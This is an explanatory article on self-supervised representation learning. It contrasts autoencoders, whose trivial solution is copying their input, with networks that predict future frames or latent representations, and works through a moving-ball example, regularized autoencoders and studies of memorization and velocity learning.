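# Predicting the future instead of copying the present: trivial solutions and learned representations in self-supervised networks

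## What autoencoders and predictive networks are trained to do

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data such as images, sound, video or text, using targets taken from the data themselves instead of labels added by people. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. A predictive network receives the earlier part of a sequence and learns to output something about the part that follows. Some engineers want the output itself, to compress pictures or generate video. Researchers in representation learning want the description of the input that the network forms during training, because a good description makes other tasks, such as recognising an object or steering a robot, easier to learn.

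An autoencoder can reach a perfect score by copying its input, without learning a useful representation. A network trained to predict a later input cannot fully succeed by copying, and many researchers have therefore concluded that prediction is the better way to learn from unlabelled data.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose the video shows a white ball on a black background, in frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Each frame is a list of 4,096 numbers, 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. The ball is four pixels wide, covers twelve pixels, and moves five pixels to the right per frame. Let $x_t$ be the frame at time $t$. The ball's position and velocity generate everything in the video, but the network receives only the pixels. Such hidden quantities are called latent variables.

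The encoder, $f$, turns the input into another list of numbers, $z_t = f(x_t)$, with, say, 32 entries. This list is the representation, the activity of a chosen inner layer used as a description of the input. The decoder, $g$, turns the representation back into 4,096 pixel values. A loss then measures how far the output is from the target, commonly as the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. A perfect output has a loss of 0. An entirely black output has a loss of 12, one for each missing white pixel. An output with the ball in a wrong position that doesn't overlap the right one has a loss of 24, because twelve white pixels are missing and twelve others are wrongly white.

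What the network outputs depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training starts from random weights. For each example the computer works out the loss, then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

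Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it over many examples. The procedure does not refer to positions or velocities. If the representation comes to hold them, that is because holding them lowered the loss, and any other weights that lower the loss as much are equally good by this measure. *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), identifies this as the main difference between representation learning and ordinary classification. Someone training a classifier wants fewer mistakes and can aim for that almost directly, whereas the loss used to train a representation is only distantly related to the representation's eventual use.

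### Three training targets

The two kinds of network can share an encoder, a decoder and a training procedure. They differ in the target.

| Training target | Loss on one example |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction: the present input | $\lVert g(f(x_t)) - x_t \rVert^2$ |
| Future-input prediction: a later input | $\lVert g(f(x_{\le t})) - x_{t+k} \rVert^2$ |
| Latent prediction: the representation of a later input | $\lVert p(f(x_{\le t})) - f(x_{t+k}) \rVert^2$ |

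The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of squared differences. The symbol $x_{\le t}$ means the frames up to and including time $t$. The network gets more than one frame because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The horizon $k$ is how many steps ahead the target is. In latent prediction, another small network, the predictor $p$, uses the representation of the past to predict the representation of the later frame, so the model doesn't need to output pixels.

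Reconstruction can be solved trivially by the identity solution, in which $g(f(x)) = x$ for every input, so the loss is zero and $z$ may be nothing more than the pixels in another order. Future-input prediction has no such perfect shortcut as long as the ball moves, because copying the latest frame leaves the ball in its old place and gives a loss of 24. Copying is still an easy partial solution wherever little changes between frames. Latent prediction can collapse because the encoder also produces the target, so an encoder that gives the same output for every frame brings the loss to zero. Collapse is the opposite failure to copying, since a constant output keeps none of the information in the input, while a copy keeps all of it without organising it.

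Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) calls one of the methods it compares "reconstruction". In that method, an encoder receives the first observation, a learned model advances the representation one action at a time, and a decoder turns each result into an image for comparison with the real later observation. By the definitions above, this is future-input prediction. Latent prediction also appears in neuroscience under other names, such as Latent Predictive Learning, a rule from Friedemann Zenke's group that changes synapses so that a network's internal activity predicts its future activity.

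### Tests for an abstract representation

Most claims in this debate are that one training target produces more "abstract" or more "useful" representations than another, and both terms need to be defined by a measurement.

Experimenters usually test for latent variables with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, collect the representations $z$ of several thousand frames for which the true position $v$ of the ball is known, fit the formula $\hat{v} = Wz + b$, and check how close $\hat{v}$ comes to $v$ on new frames. The probe is kept simple because a large network could work out the position from almost anything, including raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the encoder. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the underlying factors in good high-level representations relate to one another in simple and typically linear ways, which is a reason to expect a linear formula to be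 enough. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* fits one linear layer this way to the representations that its model predicts forward from the first observation, which tests the predictions as well as the encoder.

A linear probe can recover the ball's horizontal position perfectly from the raw pixels. With the picture's columns numbered from 1 to 64, multiplying each pixel by its column number, adding the results and dividing by twelve gives the position. A perfect probe score can therefore be misleading, because an autoencoder that merely copies its input would also achieve it. The probe can begin to distinguish encoders once the ball varies in size or a pattern moves behind it, but even then the relevant measure is the gain over the same probe on raw pixels.

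Bengio and colleagues write that more abstract concepts are generally invariant to most local changes of the input. To test a representation for this, an experimenter can hold the ball still, add noise or change the background, and compare how far the representation shifts with how far it shifts when the ball moves. A collapsed encoder passes perfectly because its output never changes, so an invariance score is informative only alongside a good probe score. Bengio and colleagues also warn that nobody can easily say in advance which variation will matter, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks with different needs. They therefore prefer to separate, or "disentangle", as many factors as possible and to discard as little information as is practical. An encoder that drops the background is more abstract by the invariance test, but it is useless for any later task that depends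 on the background. An experimenter who reports invariance has therefore chosen a range of tasks for which the ignored changes are irrelevant.

Usefulness is easier to define, because it means transfer with few labels. To test it, we use the frozen representation to answer a new question, such as whether the ball will reach the right-hand edge within ten frames, with only fifty labelled clips to learn from. We then compare the result with that of a network trained from random weights on the same clips. The test assumes that different tasks depend on overlapping sets of latent variables, so an encoder that has found them once can be reused for many tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that representation-learning methods won two transfer-learning competitions in 2011. These wins are evidence that unlabelled data help, but they don't show which training target helps most.

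### Two senses of "predictive coding"

The phrase "predictive coding" causes a good deal of confusion here, because it covers both reconstruction and prediction of the future. It names a theory in neuroscience, on which the brain's core function is to minimise the mismatch between the input it predicts and the input it receives. In the model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, each layer of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the layer below it, down to the image itself. The errors travel upward and adjust the activity of the higher layers until the prediction fits. "Prediction" in this model means explaining the present image from above. In its simplest form the network searches for

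$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert g(z) - x_t \rVert^2$$

that is, for the representation from which the decoder best reproduces the current input. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, accordingly treat the Rao–Ballard network as a kind of autoencoder, one that has only the decoder half and finds its representation by repeated adjustment. They add that such a network, without any constraint, can turn itself into the identity function.

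In what Millidge and colleagues call temporal predictive coding, the network receives the current input, and perhaps some earlier ones, and is trained to predict the next. Engineers used "predictive coding" in this sense before neuroscientists did. Early schemes for sending video over a narrow channel transmitted only the difference between each new frame and the previous one. In effect, they used a copy of the previous frame as the prediction, which worked well when a few objects moved against a still background.

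O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2021) use different words for the two senses in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, which proposes a circuit through the thalamus by which the brain might learn from its predictions. They reserve "prediction" for neural firing that anticipates a later stimulus, and use "postdiction" when the same mechanism operates on a stimulus that the brain has already begun to process, as in an autoencoder. They add that the difference depends on the predicting part of the system having no access to the current state, since it could otherwise "cheat" and report that state directly. For the ball, this means that if any information from frame $x_{t+k}$ reaches $g$ before the output is complete, the task becomes reconstruction.

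### From Helmholtz to the predictive encoder

Both senses have a precursor in the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, he argued that sensations are signs of their causes and need not resemble them. People can still learn from these signs, because the same cause under the same conditions always produces the same sign, so regularities in the world appear as regularities in sensation. People also learn by repeated trial which sensations follow from their own movements. On this view, perception consists of learned "unconscious inferences", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* treats as the centre of the theory.

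In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, trained neural networks to predict their next input. The networks stored a copy of their hidden layer at each step and fed it back in with the next input, so the representation held information about earlier inputs. One network read a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. The other bits were random. Elman chose prediction because copying each bit as it arrived would be "trivially solvable" and would require no sensitivity to order. After 600 passes through the stream, the average error dropped at every third bit, where prediction was possible, and stayed high at the others.

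The best-known experiment in the paper trained a network on words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them into a stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between sentences. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 digits, one of them a 1 and the rest 0s, so the code for "dog" had no more in common with the code for "cat" than with the code for "eat". The network, which had 150 hidden units, learned to output the code of the next word over six passes through the stream.

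The trained network's error was 0.88, only slightly better than the 1.0 that an output of all zeros gives. But nobody could predict the exact next word in such sentences, so the most a network can learn is how likely each candidate is. Elman found that the network's output was close to the actual frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 (1 means the same proportions).

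Elman then averaged the hidden activity for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs separated from nouns, then divided by whether they took an object. Nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with separate groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. A colleague, Tony Plate, pointed out that averaging can create such groups even without learning, because words of one class appear in similar contexts. So Elman repeated the analysis on every occurrence of every word and got the same tree, with no occurrence in the wrong branch. Finally, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh set of sentences while keeping the weights frozen. From context alone, the network gave "zog" the same place among the other words that "man" had held.

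Elman's result is good evidence that predicting raw input can produce classes that the input codes do not contain, but weaker evidence that prediction beats reconstruction. The sentences came from 15 templates defined over word classes, which made their structure unusually clean, and Elman trained no matching network to reproduce the current word. The case against reconstruction therefore rests on argument, though the argument is strong for this data. Because the input codes share nothing, training a network to repeat "dog" does not push its weights to represent "dog" more like "cat".

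An autoencoder becomes a predictive network when its target changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+k}$; the encoder, decoder and squared-error loss can stay the same. In his master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, *Prediction as a candidate for learning deep hierarchical models of data* (2012), Palm took up the hypothesis that predicting sensory input from moment to moment is a good learning objective, and trained what he called a "Predictive Encoder" on patches of natural video. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks* (2015) credits him with the term and explains it as an autoencoder that learns to predict future input instead of current input.

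## Copying: the trivial solution of an autoencoder

### The identity solution

Let $r(x) = g(f(x))$ be the network's output for input $x$. The identity solution is $r(x) = x$ for every input, including those that never occur in the data, so a network that has reached it reproduces a frame of random static as accurately as a frame with the white ball. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls this function "useless". According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), reconstruction error should be low on training examples, and hopefully on test examples, but high in general. A good autoencoder for the ball video would therefore reproduce frames with a ball and fail to reproduce static.

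Low error on new ball frames does not rule out copying, because the identity solution also achieves it. To detect copying, an experimenter has to feed the network inputs unlike the data and check whether the error stays low.

Most common kinds of network can represent the identity function exactly. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) gives simple constructions. One uses a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With twice as many hidden units as inputs, half can carry the positive part of each number and half the negative part, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. A convolutional network slides one small filter across the whole image, so the filter needs only a 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere else. These constructions do not show that training finds such weights.

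### Two inputs and three hidden units

Suppose that the input is only two numbers, the ball's position $x_1$ and its width $x_2$. A linear encoder multiplies them by a matrix $W_1$ with three rows and two columns, which gives three hidden values, and a linear decoder multiplies those by a matrix $W_2$ with two rows and three columns. The loss is zero for every input exactly when $W_2W_1 = I$, the identity matrix. Here are two encoders that allow this:

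| | Code | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | $z = (x_1,\; x_2,\; 0)$ | $\hat{x} = (z_1,\; z_2)$ |
| Encoder B | $z = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_2)$ | $\hat{x} = \left(\tfrac{z_1+z_2}{2},\; \tfrac{z_1-z_2}{2}\right)$ |

For a ball at position 3 with width 1, encoder A gives $(3, 1, 0)$ and encoder B gives $(4, 2, 7)$. Both decoders return $(3, 1)$, so the loss is zero in both cases, even though encoder A has one unit for position and one for width while every unit in encoder B mixes the two.

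The same is true of any $W_1$ of full rank, meaning that its two columns are not multiples of each other. The matching decoder is

$$W_2 = (W_1^\top W_1)^{-1} W_1^\top$$

and multiplying it by $W_1$ gives $I$. Six numbers drawn at random almost always form a full-rank encoder, so the encoder needs no training at all. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, state the general reason. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $G^{-1}G$ cancels in the middle. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a meaningful code from a scrambled one.

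A linear probe cannot distinguish these encoders either. If a quantity $v$ equals $a^\top x$, it also equals $a^\top W_2 z$, so for all of them the probe does equally well on $z$ and on the raw input.

### What a bottleneck changes

With only one hidden unit, the network cannot copy both numbers, because every output then lies on a single line. Subtract the average from the data, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The best reconstruction along that direction is $\hat{x} = (u^\top x)\,u$, and its error is

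$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - (u^\top x)^2$$

The average of $\lVert x \rVert^2$ does not depend on $u$, so minimising the error means maximising the average of $(u^\top x)^2$, which is the variance of the data along $u$. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, the second is the direction with the greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A linear network with $p$ hidden units keeps the first $p$ components.

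Bourlard and Kamp analysed this network in 1988. Baldi and Hornik (1989) described its whole error surface in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. They remark that learning the identity map is "not too exciting", but that a narrow layer should lead the network to an efficient compression. They prove that the surface has one minimum, up to an invertible mixing of the hidden units, and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. The error at the minimum is the sum of the variances along the dropped directions. The error on a new input depends on how far that input lies from the space the kept directions span, so this autoencoder does fail on inputs unlike its data.

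Even with a bottleneck, the matrix $G$ can still mix the $p$ hidden units freely. Baldi and Hornik expected training to find a rather random-looking mixture, and thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains geometrically that the network need only recover the right subspace, whereas principal component analysis also picks out particular axes within it.

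In 2018, a paper by Plaut reported recovering the axes themselves from a trained linear autoencoder. Kunin and colleagues then found in the code that training had included a common penalty on large weights, $\lambda(\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2)$. They proved that this penalty makes the axes recoverable from the decoder, and Plaut's original theorem was withdrawn. Their simplest case has one input and one hidden unit. Without the penalty, any two weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ give zero loss, such as 1 and 1, or 100 and 0.01. With the penalty, only the solutions $w_1 = w_2 = \pm\sqrt{1 - \lambda/x^2}$ remain. If $\lambda$ is greater than $x^2$, both weights go to zero and the network reaches the other trivial solution, a constant output.

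A direction with large variance may also be unimportant. Suppose a flickering lamp adds the same amount to all 4,096 pixels of the ball video, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance along that one direction is $4096 \times 0.1^2 \approx 41$. The ball's movement contributes at most 12 in total, spread over thousands of directions because a ball in two distant places has no white pixels in common. A linear probe can read the ball's horizontal position by weighting each pixel by its column number, but the variance along that direction is only about 0.03 if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the frame. The lamp's variance is more than a thousand times as large, so a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit would encode the lamp's brightness and discard the ball's position.

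Nonlinear networks can do better, because they can follow curved surfaces. The frames with a ball form a curved surface with two dimensions, one for each direction in which the ball can move, so two hidden units would be enough in principle. But a nonlinear network can also get around a bottleneck by memorizing the training examples. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) point out in a survey of autoencoders that even one hidden unit allows overfitting if the encoder and decoder are powerful enough to give every training example an index. The encoder would map the first frame to 1, the second to 2 and so on, and the decoder would store the frames. Limiting the number of units therefore does not limit information, because a single number of unlimited precision can carry any amount of it.

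### Do real networks learn to copy?

Whether training leads to copying depends on the architecture and the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to output their input. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, a 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single-layer network all reproduced new digits and blends of digits, but only the convolutional network came close to the identity function on images unlike these. Zhang and colleagues call learning the identity "generalization" because they chose copying as the task, but in representation learning it is a failure.

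They then cut the training set to a single 28 by 28 image of a 7. Convolutional networks of up to five layers still learned a fairly accurate identity function, apart from some errors at the edges. One image can be enough because it contains many training examples for each filter. A 5 by 5 filter on a grey image has 25 weights, and the image supplies 784 patches. For a single layer, 25 linearly independent patches are enough to fix every weight, and the only filter that fits them is the one that copies. Convolutional networks with 20 layers learned to output the 7 whatever the input, and those of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors. Fully connected networks never learned the identity from one image. Deep ones output the 7, and shallow ones produced what looked like white noise on unfamiliar inputs.

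The constant output resembles collapse, but it reaches zero loss here only because the training set has one image. With two different images, a constant output would reconstruct at least one incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how copying affected the inner layers. They passed the standard digit images through the convolutional networks trained only on the 7, and classified each digit by its similarity to labelled ones, using the activity of one layer at a time. The error rate rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. By this test, the inner layers of a network that copied well were less useful for classifying digits than the pixels were. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because the networks were trained on a single image and the classifier was very simple.

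Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, found a different outcome. An overparameterized network is one with enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. For a single linear layer $A$ that starts from zero, each step of gradient descent is

$$A \leftarrow A + \gamma\,(I - A)\,S, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Along any direction in which no training example varies from zero, $S$ is zero and the weights never change. The network ends as a projection onto the space that the training examples span, so it reproduces the training images perfectly and turns any other image into a mixture of them. It does not learn the identity unless the data fill the whole space.

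In deep networks the effect is stronger. If we repeatedly feed the output back in as input, the image drifts until it becomes one of the training examples, called an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a 14-layer network on 20 digits and found that it turned arbitrary images into a training digit in one step. Wider or deeper networks had a stronger pull towards the training examples, although they could also represent more complicated functions.

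In a follow-up, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, 2019) stored 500 photographs this way in a network of ten layers with 1,024 units each. They repeatedly fed the network's output back in as input, starting from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of noise, and every run they followed to the end arrived at a training photograph. They also trained a network to predict the next frame on 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*. Starting from noise, it replayed all 389 frames. Sequences were easier to memorise than single images. Predicting the next frame therefore doesn't prevent memorisation, even where it rules out copying.

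Copying and memorization can also occur together. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can reconstruct the data with arbitrarily small error and still have every training example as an attractor. A single pass through such a network looks like the identity, and the stored images appear only when the network is applied repeatedly.

Later work describes some cases between the two outcomes. *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) considers networks whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Without any penalty, a ReLU network of this kind learns the identity, while another kind learns a restricted form of it that works on the data and some other inputs, but not all. *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2023), which treats recovering training images from a trained network as an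 inverse problem, notes that a perfect fit usually requires a representation with more dimensions than there are training examples. The network that stored 500 photographs met this condition. An autoencoder with a thousand hidden units and a million images does not, so exact memorization of the whole set is less of a concern there than copying.

These experiments show that autoencoders with zero reconstruction error can learn different functions, depending on their depth, filter size and starting weights. They are weaker evidence of how often copying spoils an autoencoder in practice, because most of them used tiny training sets and no bottleneck or penalty, a setup engineers rarely use.

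### Sparse, contractive and variational autoencoders

The usual remedies add a term to the loss that penalizes copying. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) describe how this term opposes the reconstruction term. The added term pushes the output towards being constant, while the reconstruction term requires the network to distinguish any two examples that it must reproduce differently. As a result, the network stays sensitive only to the changes that occur in the data. In the ball example, it responds to movements of the ball but not to random changes in single pixels.

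A sparse autoencoder adds a charge for activity in the hidden layer:

$$L = \lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

If the hidden layer copies the pixels, the ball's twelve white pixels switch on twelve units, and the penalty is $12\lambda$. Now suppose each hidden unit stands for one of the 3,721 places where the ball fits in the frame, and its decoder weights draw the whole ball there. One active unit is then enough, and the penalty falls to $\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. Static would switch on thousands of units, so the network can no longer reproduce it without a large penalty. The network can nearly eliminate the penalty by making the encoder's activity a hundred times smaller and the decoder's weights a hundred times larger, so training must also limit the decoder's weights. Bank and colleagues describe another version, which measures how often each unit is active over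 a batch of examples and penalises departures from a chosen low rate.

The contractive autoencoder charges for sensitivity instead of activity. Its extra term is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the inputs:

$$\lambda \sum_{j,i} \left( \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

An encoder that copies 4,096 pixels has 4,096 derivatives equal to 1, so its penalty is $4096\lambda$. An encoder that responds only to the ball's horizontal and vertical movement is penalized for two kinds of change. It cannot drop either, because the decoder would then draw the ball in the wrong place. Here too, the encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking its output while the decoder enlarges it again. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) describes a way to prevent this, which is to make the decoder's weights the transpose of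 the encoder's, so that shrinking one shrinks the other.

A variational autoencoder puts noise into the representation itself. For each hidden unit, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives $z = \mu + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. The loss adds a charge for each unit:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

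This penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, in which case the unit is pure noise and carries no information about the input. To send a precise value, the encoder must either lower $\sigma$, which raises the last term, or spread its means far apart, which raises the first. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the penalty is at least 4.1 per unit, so it would be about 16,800 for copying 4,096 pixels at that precision and about 8 for sending two coordinates. The penalty also applies to indexing the training examples, because a decoder can tell neighbouring indices apart only if the noise is small compared with the gaps between them. The noise therefore limits information directly, whereas restricting the number of hidden units does not.

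If the penalty has too much weight relative to the reconstruction error, the solution with the lowest loss is $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input. The representation then contains no information about the input, which is collapse again. The person training the network has to choose a weight that avoids both copying and collapse, and the same is true of $\lambda$ in the sparse and contractive versions.

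### Denoising and masking

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and is trained to output the clean $x$. Copying the input no longer solves this task, because the copy includes the noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every pixel, copying gives an average loss of about 41, while an entirely black output gives a loss of 12. To do better than either, the network has to locate the ball and draw it without the noise.

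Alain and Bengio worked out what the best possible denoiser does. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the clean data, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The optimal output is a weighted average of the clean points near the corrupted one, with more weight on the more probable points. As the noise becomes small, this becomes

$$r^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + o(\sigma^2)$$

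The derivative is called the score, and it points in the direction in which the probability density of the data rises fastest. The last term shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score at $x$ is then $-x$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the formula moves an input of 2 to 1.8, and the exact answer is about 1.82. The denoiser moves the input towards the region where the data are common, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution. We can therefore estimate the score from a trained network by computing $(r(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, without knowing $p$.

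They also show that, for small noise, training a denoiser is nearly the same as adding a contractive penalty of strength $\sigma^2$ to ordinary reconstruction. This penalty applies to the whole mapping from input to output, not only to the encoder.

Two features of this result limit its use for representation learning. The first term of the formula is $x$ itself, so with very little noise the best denoiser is almost the identity, and everything it has learned about the data is in a small correction. The noise has to be large enough for that correction to matter. The theorem also concerns only the function $r$ and holds for any architecture with enough capacity, so it does not describe the hidden layer. Two networks could compute the same optimal $r$ with very different codes. *Deep Learning of Representations* similarly observes that the probabilistic interpretation of these autoencoders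 does not involve any intermediate latent variables.

Masking is a harsher corruption that erases some of the input's values. Bank and colleagues list random erasure as one of the two common kinds of noise for denoising autoencoders. If the mask hides three of the ball's white pixels, a copy leaves them black and has a loss of 3. A copy is still perfect on the visible pixels, so designers of masked autoencoders often compute the loss only on the hidden ones, so that copying the visible pixels doesn't reduce it.

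How much the network must learn depends on the shape of the mask. If the mask removes scattered single pixels, the network can fill most of the gaps by averaging their neighbours, which is close to copying. If it removes a block that covers half the ball, the network must have learned that the ball is round. If the block covers the whole ball, the network cannot tell from a single frame where the ball is behind the block.

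Neither denoising nor masking solves the problem of the flickering lamp. The lamp's light is part of the clean picture, so it is part of the target, and leaving it out adds an average of 41 per frame to the loss, compared with 12 for leaving out the ball. Sparse, contractive and variational autoencoders have the same weakness, since their target is also the full input. These methods stop the network from passing everything through, but which details are worth keeping still depends on how many pixels they affect.

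Denoising and masking show that the answer can be taken out of the input without predicting the future. In both, as in predicting a later frame, the target contains something the network did not receive. Masked video models hide blocks that span space and time, and predicting the future amounts to masking everything after time $t$.

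## Why copying fails when the target lies in the future

A network trained to predict a later input never receives the thing it has to output. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, gave this as a reason for training their speech network by prediction. Unlike an autoencoder, they argue, such a network needs no added technique to avoid the identity solution. The argument rests on three premises:

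1. The target is absent from the input.
2. Copying the input therefore leaves an error wherever the world changes.
3. A network can reduce that error only by using regularities in the change.

If all three are true, a network that predicts much better than a copy must have found some structure in how the world changes.

Let $d_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$ be the change from one frame to the next. Copying the present frame gives a loss of $\lVert d_t \rVert^2$, which is zero only if nothing changes. The last-frame baseline is the average of this loss over a data set, and a prediction error means little until we compare it with that average. In the ball video, copying gives a loss of 24, or about 0.006 per pixel. That would look excellent in a table of results, even though the copy puts the ball in the wrong place every time.

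To test the premise about regularities, write the network's output as $x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is its departure from a plain copy. The average loss is then

$$E\lVert d_t - u_t \rVert^2 = E\lVert d_t \rVert^2 - 2E[d_t \cdot u_t] + E\lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

This loss is lower than the loss of copying only if $E[d_t \cdot u_t]$ exceeds half of $E\lVert u_t \rVert^2$. The departures $u_t$ must therefore agree, at least partly, with the real changes $d_t$, so the premise holds for squared error with any architecture.

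However, the regularity can be very shallow. On the ball video, an all-black output has half the loss of copying, because white pixels usually turn black when the ball moves on. Beating the last-frame baseline is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned structure, unless it also beats the best constant output. There may also be no regularity to find. If the ball steps one pixel left or right at random, its position changes in every frame, but no predictor can do better than copying the last position.

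### What the moving ball requires

Suppose a ball moves at 3 pixels per frame, and each frame is reduced to one number, the ball's horizontal position. In three successive frames the position is 10, 13 and 16. A network that predicts the third position by copying the second predicts 13, and its squared error is $(16 - 13)^2 = 9$. A network that extrapolates from the first two predicts $13 + (13 - 10) = 16$, and its error is 0. The difference $13 - 10$ is the velocity, so the network has to compute the velocity, or something equivalent, to reach zero error.

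Predicting the future teaches a network to measure velocity only if velocity varies between clips. If every ball moves 3 pixels to the right, the network can add 3 to the present position and needs no second frame. If half of the balls move 3 pixels right and half move 3 pixels left, a network that receives one frame does best by copying the present position. For a ball at 13, guessing 13 gives a squared error of 9 in either case, whereas guessing 16 gives 0 half of the time and 36 the other half, an average of 18. To do better than copying, the network needs at least two frames, from which it can work out the velocity.

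The argument doesn't show that the encoder must learn more than a copy of its input, although people draw that conclusion from it. In the example, the encoder could pass on both positions unchanged, as the pair (10, 13), and leave the decoder to compute the velocity by subtracting them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, tested whether networks learn velocity in simulated worlds. Their networks use latent prediction, but the point about velocity is the same. They rendered two states with identical positions and opposite velocities, so the present frames matched pixel for pixel. Each network predicted several steps ahead from both states. They then compared the gap between its two predictions with the gap between the true outcomes. For a freely moving ball, a network given only one frame necessarily produced no gap, because its two inputs were the same. A network given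 three frames produced 89% of the true gap.

The three-frame network also did well on a pendulum, where its gap was 112% of the true one, but reached only 21% on a pole balanced on a moving cart. So a network can have access to velocity through past frames and still not use it. Adding an explicit motion code, built from differences between successive representations, raised the gap to 115% on the cart but lowered it to 66% on the ball.

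They also examined four models that other researchers had released. Linear probes recovered positions almost perfectly, with $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.94 to 0.98, but did no better than chance on velocity. A single frame cannot show velocity, but probes on three consecutive representations failed too, even though the models received three frames when they predicted. In one of the four worlds, the simulator damped all motion so strongly that objects stopped once nothing pushed them. Velocity hardly helps prediction there, so training does little to make a network represent it.

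### Keeping the answer out of the predictor

Whether the target is absent from the input depends on how the network and data set are built. O'Reilly and colleagues warn that a predictor can "cheat" if it has access to the answer. They argue that withholding the answer also improves learning, because a harder task pushes the network towards deeper regularities. In the brain circuit they propose, timing keeps the answer from the predictor. For about the first 75 milliseconds of a roughly 100-millisecond cycle, the neurons that deliver the outcome are silent and a prediction forms. The outcome arrives in the last 25 milliseconds. The neurons that generate the prediction also carry delayed information, so they don't have the current state to copy.

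Designers of artificial networks have to stop the network from copying the target. In *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on every step of a clip in a single pass, so each frame was both a target for the frames before it and context for the frames after it. The model uses attention, which lets each part of the input draw on other parts, so without restrictions it could use a frame to predict that same frame. To prevent this, they let each frame draw only on itself and earlier frames, and kept the predictions for different future frames from drawing on one another. For still images, they showed the model a sequence of growing crops and computed the loss only on the newly revealed area, because the model would only have been reconstructing the rest.

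Even part of the target frame can reveal much of the rest. In the same work, a version that predicted one patch at a time, from all the patches before it, reached 53.2% on a test of recognising actions in video, while a version that predicted the whole next frame at once, with the same targets, reached 72.3%. A likely reason is that a network can fill in most of a frame from neighbouring patches. If it already has the left half of the ball, it can place the right half without knowing the ball's velocity.

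Overlapping windows cause a simpler leak. If a network receives frames 1 to 8 and must output frames 5 to 12, half of the target is already in the input. The same thing can happen when a decoder produces a long prediction. If it receives the true frame $t+3$ when it must output frame $t+4$, it only has to predict one step, and it can do nearly as well by copying the recent frame as by using the representation of the past. Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs*, therefore treated feeding the decoder the frame it had just generated as a design choice.

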